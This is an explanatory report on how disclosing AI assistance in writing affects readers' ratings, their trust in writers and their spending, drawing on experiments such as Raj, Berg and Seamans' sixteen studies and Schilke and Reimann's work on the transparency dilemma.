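# Disclosing AI help with writing: effects on perceived quality, trust and the choices writers make

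## What it means to disclose AI help with writing

An AI disclosure is a statement by a writer or publisher telling readers that artificial intelligence was used to produce a text. It may be a line under a news article, a tag on a story posted online or a paragraph at the end of a research paper. Watermarks do not count, since only software can read them. Many readers say they want disclosures. In a survey of more than 6,000 people by the journalism project Trusting News, 93.8% of news readers hoped that journalists would disclose their use of AI (cited in Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026, *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*). European Union law has required companies to disclose AI-generated content in some cases since August 2026. Yet in many experiments, people rated a text or its writer lower once they learned that AI had been involved. This report uses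 "disclosure penalty" to mean the fall in ratings caused by the disclosure alone, with the text unchanged.

Suppose a writer drafts an essay about her divorce. The events, the opinions and the first version of every sentence are hers. She then asks a chatbot to improve the order and smooth the style, and accepts about half of its changes. When a magazine agrees to publish the essay, she can tell readers nothing about using AI, add a line saying that she used it, or describe what the chatbot did.

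Kate Gilgan was in a similar position. In autumn 2025 the *New York Times* published her essay about losing custody of her young son at the height of her alcoholism, without any mention of AI. Months later another writer posted an excerpt online and said it read like "AI slop". Futurism reported that Gilgan then told *The Atlantic* she had copied no language from a chatbot but had used several for "inspiration and guidance and correction". *Paper of Record*, a later Futurism article, calls the answer to whether AI produced the essay "complicated".

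In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI to write an opinion piece for the *Wall Street Journal*. *Billionaire Admits Wall Street Journal Op-Ed Was Written Using AI* (Welch, 2026) quotes him as saying "I'm not embarrassed", and *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports that he compared the practice to using a calculator. The *Journal*'s Paul Gigot defended the piece, saying that what matters is whether it reflects the author's original argument. The *New York Times* bars the use of AI to draft guest essays. So using AI without saying so can be ordinary practice at one newspaper and concealment at another, because it is concealment only when a rule or readers' expectations call for disclosure.

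### How much AI, and for what

"AI was used" is true of Gilgan's essay, of Druckenmiller's, and of a letter in which a grammar checker moved one comma. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer scale, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Applied to prose, it runs roughly as follows.

| Level | Name | What AI did |
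|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Nothing |
| 1 | Automation | Corrected spelling and grammar |
| 2 | Brainstorming | Suggested ideas, outlines or summaries; a person wrote the text |
| 3 | Moderate AI | Lightly edited some passages without changing their meaning |
| 4 | Major AI | Contributed as much as a human co-author would |
| 5 | Full AI | Generated the whole document, even if a person edited it afterwards |

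The divorce essay is hard to place even on this scale. Advice about structure belongs at Level 2 if the writer carries it out herself, and light polishing belongs at Level 3. If the new order substantially changed the essay's meaning, the essay belongs at Level 4. The ranking is also open to dispute, because an essay would get a lower number if a chatbot suggested its central idea than if a chatbot tidied a few paragraphs, yet readers of a personal essay might well mind the borrowed idea more.

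For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish AI-assisted text from AI-generated text. AI-assisted text is written by a person who used AI for part of the work, such as ideas, drafting or editing. AI-generated text takes its wording entirely or almost entirely from a model, but it can be divided further. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) classifies each passage by how it was produced: from a short prompt, from a detailed prompt that sets out audience, tone and argument, or through a long conversation or a designed sequence of steps.

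Fang and colleagues instead describe the process by four properties, none of which a yes-or-no label conveys. Replaceability is how far the writer could have produced comparable work without AI. Effortfulness is how much work she put in, and intentionality is how far she steered the model towards her own plan. Directness is how much of the model's output went into the final text unchanged. When they asked people whether a writer needed to disclose AI help, the answers depended on replaceability, intentionality and directness, but effortfulness made no detectable difference.

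Some writers cannot accurately disclose AI help because they do not know what their tools changed. *This is supposed to be hard* (Southard, 2026) quotes the publishing commentator Jane Friedman on writers who believe they have been falsely accused of using AI. Friedman finds that they have often let Copilot, Grammarly or a similar tool revise their work without fully understanding what it was doing. Southard considers writers at fault if they do not know what is in their final drafts.

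Readers guess at what a short label leaves out, and they may guess wrong. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment on news headlines, from which researchers concluded that people took "AI-generated" to mean that a machine had done everything without human supervision. A vague line under the divorce essay could therefore suggest far more AI than the writer used. Steven Rosenbaum, whose book on AI and truth turned out to contain fabricated or misattributed quotations, writes in MediaPost's *I'm Out Of Exile* (2026) that he doubts we learn very much from the binary question "Did you use AI to write this?"

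### Three things a disclosure can change

A reader who learns that a chatbot helped write an essay may find the essay less original, moving or accurate. She may think less of the writer's style or honesty. Or she may act differently, by giving up halfway, declining to pay, or not passing the essay on to a friend. Her opinion of the essay, her opinion of the writer and her behavior can change separately.

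Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 Americans read the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of Jason Brown. Half were told that ChatGPT was the author, and the other half were led to believe it was Brown. The researchers stopped the story in the middle and asked how much of a fifty-cent bonus readers would give up, or how many minutes of typing work they would do, to read the end. Readers who knew about the AI rated the story clearly lower, especially on authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But they offered nearly the same amount of money, with a difference of 0.2 cents, and had spent about as long reading. This held even among the roughly 36% who said they would pay more for human writing.

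Disclosure can also change readers' behaviour without changing their ratings. Prajod and colleagues gave 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure, or a detailed one that listed what the AI had done and confirmed that human editors had reviewed the result. With the one-line disclosure, trust scores and willingness to subscribe were about the same as with none, but readers checked the sources more often. With the detailed disclosure, trust and willingness to subscribe fell, and readers checked sources more often still. The sample was small, but the results suggest that a disclosure can have an effect even when trust scores don't change.

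Most studies measure only ratings. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?*, a review for website designers, highlights an exception by Zoe Purcell and colleagues, in which strangers decided how much real money to send to the writer of a message. Labelling the message as AI-assisted changed neither the amounts sent nor the ratings of the writer's trustworthiness.

### The label experiment

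Most of the evidence on the penalty comes from experiments that randomly divide readers into groups, give every group the same text but a different account of where it came from, and compare the average ratings. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) did this with 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, it ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The researchers also varied the article's slant and whether people first read an explanation of generative AI, but spread both evenly across the labelled and unlabelled groups. On a five-point accuracy scale, readers rated the labelled article 0.163 points lower on average.

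Random assignment lets us attribute that gap to the label. Each reader has two possible ratings, *r*₁ if she sees the label and *r*₀ if she doesn't. The label's effect on her is *r*₁ − *r*₀, which nobody can observe because she reads the article only once, in one form. But her age, taste and opinion of ChatGPT don't affect which form she gets, so the average rating in the labelled group is a fair estimate of the average *r*₁ for everyone in the study, and the other group's average is a fair estimate of the average *r*₀. The difference between these averages estimates the label's average effect. The groups can still differ by chance, but these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. Both groups read the same prose, so its quality cannot explain the gap.

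The result depends on what the comparison group believes. Readers who see no label, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, probably assume a human author. If researchers instead tell them that a person wrote the text, part of the difference in ratings may come from the human label raising scores. *Know Your Author* (2026) reports an experiment in which short stories averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, but the differences were small enough to be chance. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), some readers chose between literary passages without knowing who wrote them, some saw the true authors, and some saw AI passages under a human name. Comparing these groups separates readers' preference for the wording from their reaction to the byline.

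Other studies have used different procedures. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), people rated the author of a text on five questions, learned that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of it, and then answered the same questions again. This allows a comparison of each reader's ratings before and after disclosure, but repeating the questions makes the purpose of the study fairly obvious. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), people first wrote articles with different kinds of AI help, and other people then judged the articles with or without a true account of that help.

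Participants in these studies read texts the researchers gave them, usually by writers they didn't know, rather than a magazine they had paid for and were reading at home. Prajod and colleagues told participants to read the disclosure first, whereas a subscriber may never notice one at the bottom of the page. Abel and Johnson point out that their participants were halfway through the story when they made their offers, so the results may not apply to the decision to start reading. They add that people might pay extra for human work when they choose in public, to show what they value.

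Random assignment guarantees a fair comparison only among the people who took part. Volunteers on survey websites may react differently from the public, which is why Wang and colleagues drew their sample from postal addresses. Even that sample may no longer represent readers at the end of 2026, who have had two more years to form opinions about generative AI. Just over half of the people asked in 2024 had heard little or nothing about it, or were unsure whether they had.

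Another limit for the divorce essayist is that the experiment holds the text fixed, so it measures the harm from her disclosure but not any benefit from the chatbot's help. She could also publish her rougher draft with nothing to disclose, and a label experiment cannot show whether readers would have preferred it.

### Mediators and vignettes

The basic experiment shows that a label lowers a rating, but not why. To investigate why, researchers often also measure a belief, such as how authentic the text seems, meaning how far readers take it as the sincere expression of a person's own thought or experience. Suppose labelled essays score half a point lower overall, but only a tenth of a point lower among readers who find the essay equally authentic. The other four tenths then appear to arise because the label makes the essay seem less authentic. Authenticity is then called a mediator, a measured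 belief through which the disclosure appears, statistically, to affect the rating.

The experiment doesn't prove that the label lowers readers' opinion of the essay by making it seem less authentic, because the researchers randomly assigned the label but not readers' beliefs about authenticity. A reader who disliked the essay after seeing the label might also rate it as less authentic, which would produce the same statistical result. And if the label lowers several beliefs at once, such as those about effort, warmth and authenticity, it is hard to separate their effects.

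In a vignette study, participants read a short description of a situation, not the text itself, and say what they think of it. Fang and colleagues used this method because they could not control how people really write with AI. Each of their 727 participants imagined being either the reader or the writer of something like a cover letter, a tutorial or a story, learned how the writer had used AI, and answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary. This method lets researchers test many combinations of circumstances, but what people say about an imagined case may not match what they would do with their own writing. They may also choose the answer that makes them look honest, although in this study those who imagined being the writer still saw less need to disclose than those who imagined being the reader.

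### The writer's dilemma

Disclosing AI help has an immediate downside for the writer. In 16 experiments on creative writing, disclosure lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. Staying silent does the writer no harm unless a reader, a platform or a detector (software that estimates from the wording whether AI generated a text) reveals the AI help. The management researchers Schilke and Reimann, in an article for the University of Arizona, say their findings suggest that such exposure erodes trust even more than disclosure does.

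A writer who cares only about her reputation does better to keep quiet about AI help when the loss from being found out, multiplied by the chance of being found out, is less than the loss from disclosing. If being found out would hurt her three times as much as disclosing, she does better to keep quiet unless the chance of being found out is above one in three. Some writers disclose anyway because they think it is right, and this calculation doesn't include that motive.

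She has no good way to estimate *p*, though detectors have probably raised it. When the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert published an opinion essay in the *New York Times* in November 2026, readers ran it through the detector Pangram and posted the verdict that AI had probably generated over 70% of it. *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpert denies using AI. Detectors make mistakes, so suspicion can also fall on writers who had nothing to disclose. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) describes writers who say that editors' software wrongly flagged their work. Clearing one's name isn't easy either. *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) recounts how an agent dropped a novelist over suspected AI use although she had produced 11 drafts,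 character notes and plotting plans.

If most writers who use AI weigh the consequences of disclosing it and stay silent, readers as a group are worse off. They can't tell from a missing disclosure how a writer worked, and the few writers who do disclose take a penalty that the others escape. Readers also lose a reason to check what they read. *Show Us the Prompts* (Boudry, 2026) describes a university rector who gave an inaugural address written by AI, in which three of the four quotations were fabricated. An audience that knew about the AI might have checked them. Wang and colleagues raise a related worry that labelling only some texts may lead people to put more trust in inaccurate unlabelled ones, because people assume that unlabelled text is written by humans.

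## How much a disclosure lowers ratings of the text

The best evidence on how much disclosing AI help lowers ratings of poems and short stories comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), the study that produced the 6.2% average. In it, Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 online experiments, run between March 2023 and June 2024 with 27,491 people in the United States. They preregistered every experiment, recording the design and planned analysis before collecting any data.

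### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

Each participant read a short piece of writing and rated it. ChatGPT wrote the pieces in all but one of the experiments. The researchers told some readers, chosen at random, that an AI had written the piece, and told others that a person had. In the early experiments, readers rated the piece's quality, its creativity and how much they enjoyed it from 1 to 7. Most of the later experiments used a measure of the piece's overall appeal.

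The comparison group may have rated the text somewhat higher because they believed a person wrote it. The writer's reputation probably added very little, because nearly every experiment described the supposed writer only as "a participant in a prior study".

In 14 of the 16 experiments, readers who believed that AI was involved gave significantly lower ratings. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary written for publishers, reports a pooled effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Readers' ratings of the same text vary a lot, and the standard deviation measures that variation. If we picked at random one reader who had been told about the AI and one who had not, the one who had been told would give the lower rating about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no penalty.

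On the seven-point scale, a 6.2% fall takes a story that would have averaged 5 down to about 4.7. That drop will rarely turn a story readers like into one they dislike, but it matters more when someone is choosing a few pieces out of many. Suppose a magazine gives each submission to one reader and accepts the top 5%, and disclosure lowers ratings by 0.24 standard deviations. A story that would have had a 5% chance of acceptance now has about a 3% chance.

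In the last experiment, the researchers used five winners of a *Writer's Digest* short story competition from 2018 to 2022, because stories by ChatGPT might have been weak enough to invite suspicion. People had presumably written all five without AI. Each of the 1,572 readers was told that an AI model had generated the story, that a person had written it, or that a person had written it using an AI model. Readers told that an AI model had generated the story rated its appeal 0.393 points lower than readers told only that a person had written it, and those told that a person had used an AI model rated it 0.390 points lower.

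This is discouraging for someone like the divorce essayist, who did most of the work herself. An earlier, similar experiment with 665 readers and stories by ChatGPT also found no reliable difference between the two disclosures, and the estimated penalty was slightly larger for the collaboration. However, "using an AI model" is vague, and these experiments didn't test a disclosure saying that AI had only corrected the grammar or suggested a new order for the paragraphs.

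### Attempts to remove the penalty

In most of the 16 experiments, Raj and his colleagues looked for conditions that would shrink the penalty. They first varied the text, on the theory that readers would mind AI less when a piece seemed less human. They then tried changing how readers approached the piece, what readers believed about AI, and how the disclosure described the AI.

| What the researchers changed | Experiments | Effect on the penalty |
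|---|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narration | 2 | No consistent change |
| Poetry or prose; happy, sad or neutral content | 1 | No reliable change |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | 2 | Contradictory results |
| Asking readers to judge artistry or objective quality | 1 | No change |
| An article praising AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | 1 | No change |
| Factual information about the AI | 1 | No change |
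| Giving the AI human traits, such as a name and gender | 5 | Larger in one, no change in four |
| Describing AI as a tool, or the text as a collaboration | 4 | No reliable reduction |

Experiments that varied the stories' characters gave inconsistent results. In the first, the penalty on creativity and enjoyment was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people, as the researchers had predicted. In the second, with revised stories and 3,510 readers, the advantage for aliens disappeared, and stories about animals had a larger penalty than stories about people. The researchers repeated their tests because testing many variations on several ratings will produce a few differences by chance.

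Giving the AI human traits did not consistently increase the drop in ratings after disclosure. In an experiment with 864 readers, introducing the AI with a name, a gender and a picture made the drop larger. Two close repetitions with about 900 readers each found no such effect, although the second used even more human language about the AI.

The articles about AI's abilities were a more direct attempt to change readers' minds. Before rating a story, some participants read about AI's impressive emotional capabilities, some about its cognitive capabilities, and some about quantum computing. Others rated the story first. Disclosure lowered ratings by about the same amount in every group. Berg told the University of Michigan that "nothing reliably reduced the bias".

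### Uneven results

The results behind the average varied somewhat between experiments. In the main analysis of one experiment with 2,755 readers of poems and prose, the AI label lowered ratings of enjoyment but not of quality or creativity. In the main analysis of the larger experiment on characters, the label lowered ratings of creativity and enjoyment but did not clearly lower ratings of quality.

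These two null results each apply to only one kind of text, because the statistical models allowed the label's effect to differ between kinds and the main estimate was for the baseline kind. In the experiment on characters, the baseline was stories about people. The penalty on quality was significantly larger for stories about animals, so the null result doesn't mean that readers in general thought the labelled stories were just as good.

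The result of the experiment with 864 readers is harder to explain. A disclosure that mentioned "an advanced AI model" without human traits had no detectable effect on appeal. This may be chance, since an experiment of this size will sometimes fail to detect an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Raj and colleagues published all 16 experiments, including those that contradicted their predictions, so their average is more trustworthy than one from a literature where disappointing results go unpublished. They left out only a pilot that included non-fiction, and they report that including it hardly changes the average.

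The participants all came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. According to Dolan (2026), Raj's team acknowledges in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that Prolific's members tend to be fairly comfortable with technology. It isn't obvious whether this makes the estimate too low or too high.

### Authenticity as an explanation

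Across the experiments, the researchers also asked readers about more than a dozen beliefs that might explain the penalty. These included how much effort the piece seemed to have taken, how human and meaningful it felt, and whether its author understood human feelings. The researchers concluded that perceived authenticity explained the penalty best.

They had three reasons. First, authenticity was a mediator in all eight experiments that measured it. Across those eight, the AI disclosure lowered evaluations by 0.327 points, of which 0.292 ran statistically through authenticity. The remaining 0.034 was small enough to be chance. Second, readers who found a piece more authentic rated it higher even after the researchers accounted for the other beliefs measured. Third, authenticity could explain lower ratings for a poem, a story about robots and a prize-winning piece of realism alike, whereas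 emotional content, for example, would fit some of these better than others.

The statistics don't prove that a loss of authenticity causes the lower ratings. In the experiment with 3,510 readers, the penalty disappeared when the researchers controlled for beliefs about authenticity, but it also disappeared when they controlled instead for beliefs about profundity, emotion, meaningfulness, effort or worth. These beliefs can't each be the whole cause.

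The articles about AI's abilities give a second reason. In several experiments, readers' beliefs about AI's emotional capabilities accounted for the penalty just as authenticity did. If those beliefs caused the penalty, raising readers' opinion of these capabilities should have reduced it. The researchers had checked in advance that their article raised readers' opinion, but the penalty didn't change. The article may have changed opinions too little to matter, but this is also what we would expect if the beliefs accompanied low ratings without causing them.

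*Know Your Author*, the small experiment with two 200-word stories, shows that testing for a mediator can mislead. Readers guessed that a story had taken about 148 minutes to write when it carried a human name and about 6 minutes when it carried the name of the AI model Claude, but they enjoyed it about equally in both cases. With perceived writing time as the mediator, the analysis estimated that the AI label reduced enjoyment of one story by about a point on a seven-point scale by making it seem quick to write. Because the overall difference was small, this implied that the label also increased enjoyment by about a point in some other, unexplained way. A simpler explanation seems to be that people who enjoyed the story guessed that its author had spent longer on it.

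A better test of authenticity would vary it directly. Researchers could disclose AI help to all readers, tell a random half that the story drew on the writer's own experience, and see whether that half rated the story higher. None of the 16 experiments did this. Authenticity is therefore a plausible explanation with consistent statistical support, but it hasn't been tested directly, unlike the belief in AI's emotional capabilities, which failed such a test.

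### News, travel tips and jokes

News readers may not mind whether a writer who used AI was sincere, but they want the facts to be right. In the British experiment with an article on universal basic income, disclosing AI use lowered accuracy ratings by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the range from the lowest possible rating to the highest. The equivalent drop in the eight fiction and poetry experiments was about 5.5%, assuming a seven-point scale.

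Wang and colleagues also found that readers of the labelled article were slightly less interested in learning more about universal basic income, by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. But they supported the policy just as much as other readers did, and they were no more worried about misinformation online. The researchers suggest that people's views on a policy are too settled for one label to change. This is reassuring for a government that wants to label its leaflets, but less so for a journalist, because the label made people trust an article less regardless of whether it was true.

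Giving people a short, neutral explanation of generative AI first reduced the accuracy penalty by 0.160 points. As about half the participants read it, this implies a penalty of roughly 0.24 points among those who didn't and 0.08 among those who did. Wang and colleagues had expected the explanation to increase the penalty by drawing attention to the label. They think it may instead have made AI seem more normal, at a time when many British adults had barely heard of it.

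This differs from the fiction experiments, where reading about AI made no difference. Readers may doubt a text's accuracy partly because they don't know what the technology is, so information may reduce those doubts. It may not help readers who want a story to come from a person, because they already know that AI was involved. But this is only a guess, since the two studies used different texts, countries and explanations.

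An earlier experiment found a smaller effect on non-fiction. Rae (2024), in *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions*, showed 1,641 people short human-written texts, which were either news reports, descriptions of museums, articles on mental health or jokes. Each participant saw three texts of one kind. Rae randomly assigned one text only a person's name, one a name "with AI assistance", and one the label "AI-generated".

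| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Person | Person with AI assistance | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the text | 3.36 | 3.30 | 3.27 |
| Creator's qualifications | 3.34 | 3.26 | 3.23 |
| Effort put in | 3.24 | 3.18 | 3.12 |

In this experiment, labels disclosing AI use made people think less of whoever had produced the text and feel a little less satisfied. The labels had no significant effect on how original, well presented or trustworthy people found the texts, or on how likely they were to share them. Rae had also predicted that the penalty would be greatest for news and least for jokes, but found no such pattern.

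The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of 0.09 points in satisfaction, so it would probably have detected a penalty on originality as large as the one Raj and his colleagues found on creativity. The results may differ because participants read different kinds of text. A museum description is useful if it tells you what is in the museum, and few readers would expect it to express the writer's personal thoughts or feelings. When Rae asked participants why they had chosen one text over the others, hardly any mentioned who or what had created it. They mentioned their own interests or which news story had the most detail.

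Rae's result on trustworthiness is harder to reconcile with the British result on accuracy. The British participants saw a sentence and an icon saying that ChatGPT had generated the whole report, while Rae's participants saw a short byline. Rae's participants also saw all three labels in turn, and some may have tried to be fair once they noticed that the labels differed.

### What readers do with their money and time

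There is little evidence that readers who rate a disclosed story lower also pay less for it or give up on it sooner. Only one of the 16 fiction experiments offered a choice involving money, in which readers could give up a $0.10 bonus to read another piece. Those who believed that AI had written the first piece were about as willing to do so as the others. But the plain AI disclosure didn't lower ratings of appeal in this experiment, the one with 864 readers, so it doesn't show whether people who dislike a disclosed story will still pay for more.

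Abel and Johnson's experiment, in which readers bid for the end of an interrupted story, is more informative because its ratings did fall. The AI label lowered an overall index of the story's quality by 0.28 standard deviations. Its estimated effect on the money and work that readers offered was close to zero, and Abel and Johnson could rule out a drop of more than 0.18 standard deviations. So any drop in what readers offered was smaller than the drop in their ratings. One sign that readers were less attentive was that the share who could remember who had said a certain line was 6.6 percentage points lower when the label named ChatGPT.

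Results from a real marketplace look different. In August 2023 the crowdfunding website Kickstarter, where people pledge money to proposed projects, began requiring creators to explain how they used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared projects that involved AI with projects that did not, before and after the rule. They estimate that the rule reduced the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%.

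Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among other projects from the change among AI projects. If Kickstarter as a whole had a bad year, that would affect both groups and cancel out. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rule, which may not be true. Public opinion of AI may have worsened during the same period, or less capable creators may have started using it. In either case, AI projects would have raised less money even without the rule.

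The figure also covers all kinds of projects, so a novelist can't use it to predict how her own campaign would do. Unlike readers, backers can't read the finished book, and have to judge from the campaign page whether its creator can deliver one. In follow-up experiments, Wang and Liang found that people were less willing to pledge when a disclosure described more use of AI, apparently because they thought the creator less competent. Backers can also choose from many other projects, which may be why the losses were so much larger than 6.2%. If someone likes two projects almost equally, a small doubt about one can lead her to give all her money to the other.

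Disclosure can also improve people's response to a text. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports a social media experiment and a survey in which consumers responded more favourably to advertising copy when they learned that ChatGPT had written it or helped to write it. People don't usually expect advertisements to express sincere feelings, so there may be less authenticity to lose. The novelty of ChatGPT may also have helped.

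Many readers won't notice a disclosure or will forget it. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or an AI-generated image. On average, demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed. But many participants misremembered where the picture came from, and those who believed it was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when they had seen the real photograph. In *Know Your Author*, 43 of the 300 participants could not correctly say who had written the story they had just read.

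There is little direct evidence of how disclosure affects what readers do outside experiments, such as whether they buy a novel or finish a serial. In January 2025 Abel and Johnson noted that online retailers had begun to require labels on AI-generbooks, but that nobody had yet studied how the labels affected sales. A planned experiment on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer website, will randomly vary the AI labels on answers and measure how users interact with them, according to its registration, *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*. For now, writers have to extrapolate the effect on their sales from small bonuses in surveys and pledges on Kickstarter.

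### Whether the penalty has shrunk

The penalty might fade as people get used to AI, or grow as they tire of it. *Art-ificial Intelligence*, which presented the earliest results from Raj's team in March 2023, reported that disclosure lowered ratings of emotional first-person poems but had no meaningful effect on short stories. By the time Raj withdrew the paper in June 2024, the team's later experiments had found a penalty on stories too. Those experiments used different texts and a newer version of ChatGPT, so they don't show that the penalty grew.

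The penalty stayed about the same over the 15 months of the 16 experiments, but that period was short and ended two and a half years ago. Raj told Dolan that "everything with AI is a moving target right now".

The later evidence is patchy. Abel and Johnson, who collected their data in December 2024, found a penalty of 0.28 standard deviations, slightly more than the earlier average. *Know Your Author*, which used stories generated in May 2025, found no reliable penalty, though readers rated stories labelled as AI-written about 0.14 standard deviations lower than those labelled as human-written. Only about 80 readers saw each label, and a study needs about 270 in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a penalty of 0.24 standard deviations. The result is therefore compatible with either no penalty or one as large as in earlier studies. In October 2025, *Understanding Reader Perception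 Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* reported that people still thought less of authors after learning that AI was involved, though it measured opinions of the author more than of the text.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who already know AI well are more forgiving. If they are, the penalty might shrink as more people learn about AI. The British news experiment suggests they may be, since a few sentences of explanation removed about two thirds of the accuracy penalty. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts* also found that people who knew more about AI were more tolerant. But familiarity with AI made no consistent difference in the fiction experiments, and Abel and Johnson found no difference either. Experience with AI may reduce people's doubts about its accuracy but not their wish for a story to come from a person.

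Comparing these studies can't show whether the penalty has changed, because they differ in their texts, labels, questions and participants. The clearest test would be to repeat one of the old experiments exactly. The experiment with the five prize-winning stories would be a good choice, because people wrote the stories and so improvements in AI don't affect them. No one appears to have published such a repetition.

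## How trust in the writer changes with disclosure, silence and exposure

Disclosing AI help can harm a writer more than it harms her text. Someone reading a cover letter, an apology or a teacher's comments is usually deciding whether to rely on the person who sent it, while a reader of a short story may hardly think about its author. Researchers have measured how people judge a writer who discloses AI help, says nothing about it, declares that she used no AI, or is exposed by someone else after hiding it.

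### Thirteen experiments on disclosure

The broadest evidence comes from *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in which the management researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments where people judged someone who either disclosed using AI or did not. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person, for example by giving someone an important task without checking their work. Their article for the Mexican business school EGADE, *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, lists emails, application letters, tax estimates and graphic design among the experiments' tasks. The more than 5,000 participants included students, legal analysts and hiring managers.

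Disclosing AI use lowered trust in every experiment. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

Students who learned that a professor used AI to grade trusted the professor less than students who learned that a teaching assistant had done the grading, and less than students who learned nothing about how the professor graded, according to Glessmer (2025), in *Currently readin Schilke & Reimann (2025) on "The transparency dilemma"*. The students who learned about the AI were therefore not simply objecting to a professor who delegates.

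Schilke and Reimann also looked for ways to disclose AI use without losing trust. They tried gentler wordings, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output. They tried telling participants that disclosure was mandatory, in case people would be more forgiving of a required statement. They also tested people who already knew about the AI. Disclosure lowered trust in every case. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate, but not among people who often used AI themselves.

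Disclosure reduced trust however it was worded, but the loss may be smaller with some wordings than with others. Explaining that a chatbot only corrected her grammar may therefore still help a writer, though she shouldn't expect the explanation, or a magazine's disclosure rule, to protect her completely.

### Why AI help seems improper

Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust through legitimacy, the judgement that a way of working is proper by the norms of its setting. People still expect work to reflect the effort and judgement of the person who presents it. When that person discloses AI help, people learn that he has departed from the norm and become less sure what else he might do. He can lose far more trust by breaking a norm than he gains by following it, because everyone takes following it for granted.

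This account can explain why participants trusted a person who used AI even less than they trusted an AI system that did the same task alone. A general distrust of machines can't explain this, because adding a person who might catch the AI's mistakes should have increased trust. A professor who hands essays to AI for grading may seem to be avoiding his job, an impression that an AI system grading alone doesn't give. Readers also can't tell which parts of the work the professor did.

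Three of the 13 experiments tested legitimacy as an explanation, and all three supported it. Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, then divided legitimacy into the beliefs that a person works in a typical way, is committed to the job and is authentic. They asked 94 people to imagine working for a warehouse company and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while others saw only a spinning loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. The disclosure also lowered all three beliefs.

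The researchers propose that people quickly notice that using AI is unusual, then think harder about whether the director is committed and sincere. Their statistics fit this sequence, but they acknowledge that measuring mediators can't establish it.

Another reason for caution is that lower perceived commitment, analysed alone, accounted for a 0.63-point fall in trust, which is more than the total fall of 0.43 points. As in *Know Your Author*, people's overall reaction may have influenced their other answers. Saving effort is also worse in a dismissal letter than in most writing, so the result may not apply to a routine memo.

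Some people don't object to AI help. In the same article, Schilke and Reimann describe asking 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who disclosed using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. When asked whether this raised any concerns about social appropriateness, 54 said no. The researchers weren't trying to estimate how common such concerns are, but their explanation for the loss of trust applies only to people who have them. Their theory predicts that if AI use comes to seem typical, fewer people will object and disclosure will reduce trust less.

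### Judgements of competence and effort

Readers may also decide that a writer who used AI is lazy or bad at her job. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Reif, Larrick and Soll report four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. Employees expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI, and people did judge AI users that way.

Reif and colleagues' poster *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024) reports that people judged employees who got help from AI to be less competent, less diligent and lazier than employees who got help from another source or had no help. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users less often. These experiments covered work in general, but they suggest that mentioning a chatbot in a job application may hurt the applicant's chances.

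*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested whether people would pay to punish someone for using AI. In the first stage, participants counted emojis in five crowded pictures and earned a bonus of 20 pence for each correct answer. Some could look up answers provided by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the second stage, 491 British adults each received 40 pence and could spend any of it to reduce the bonus of someone who had answered all five correctly. Each penny spent destroyed five pence of the bonus. They gained nothing from this and kept whatever they didn't spend.

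The researchers either told them how often the other person had used the AI or passed on that person's own report.

| Answers looked up, out of 5 | Share of bonus destroyed, observed use | Share of bonus destroyed, self-reported use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
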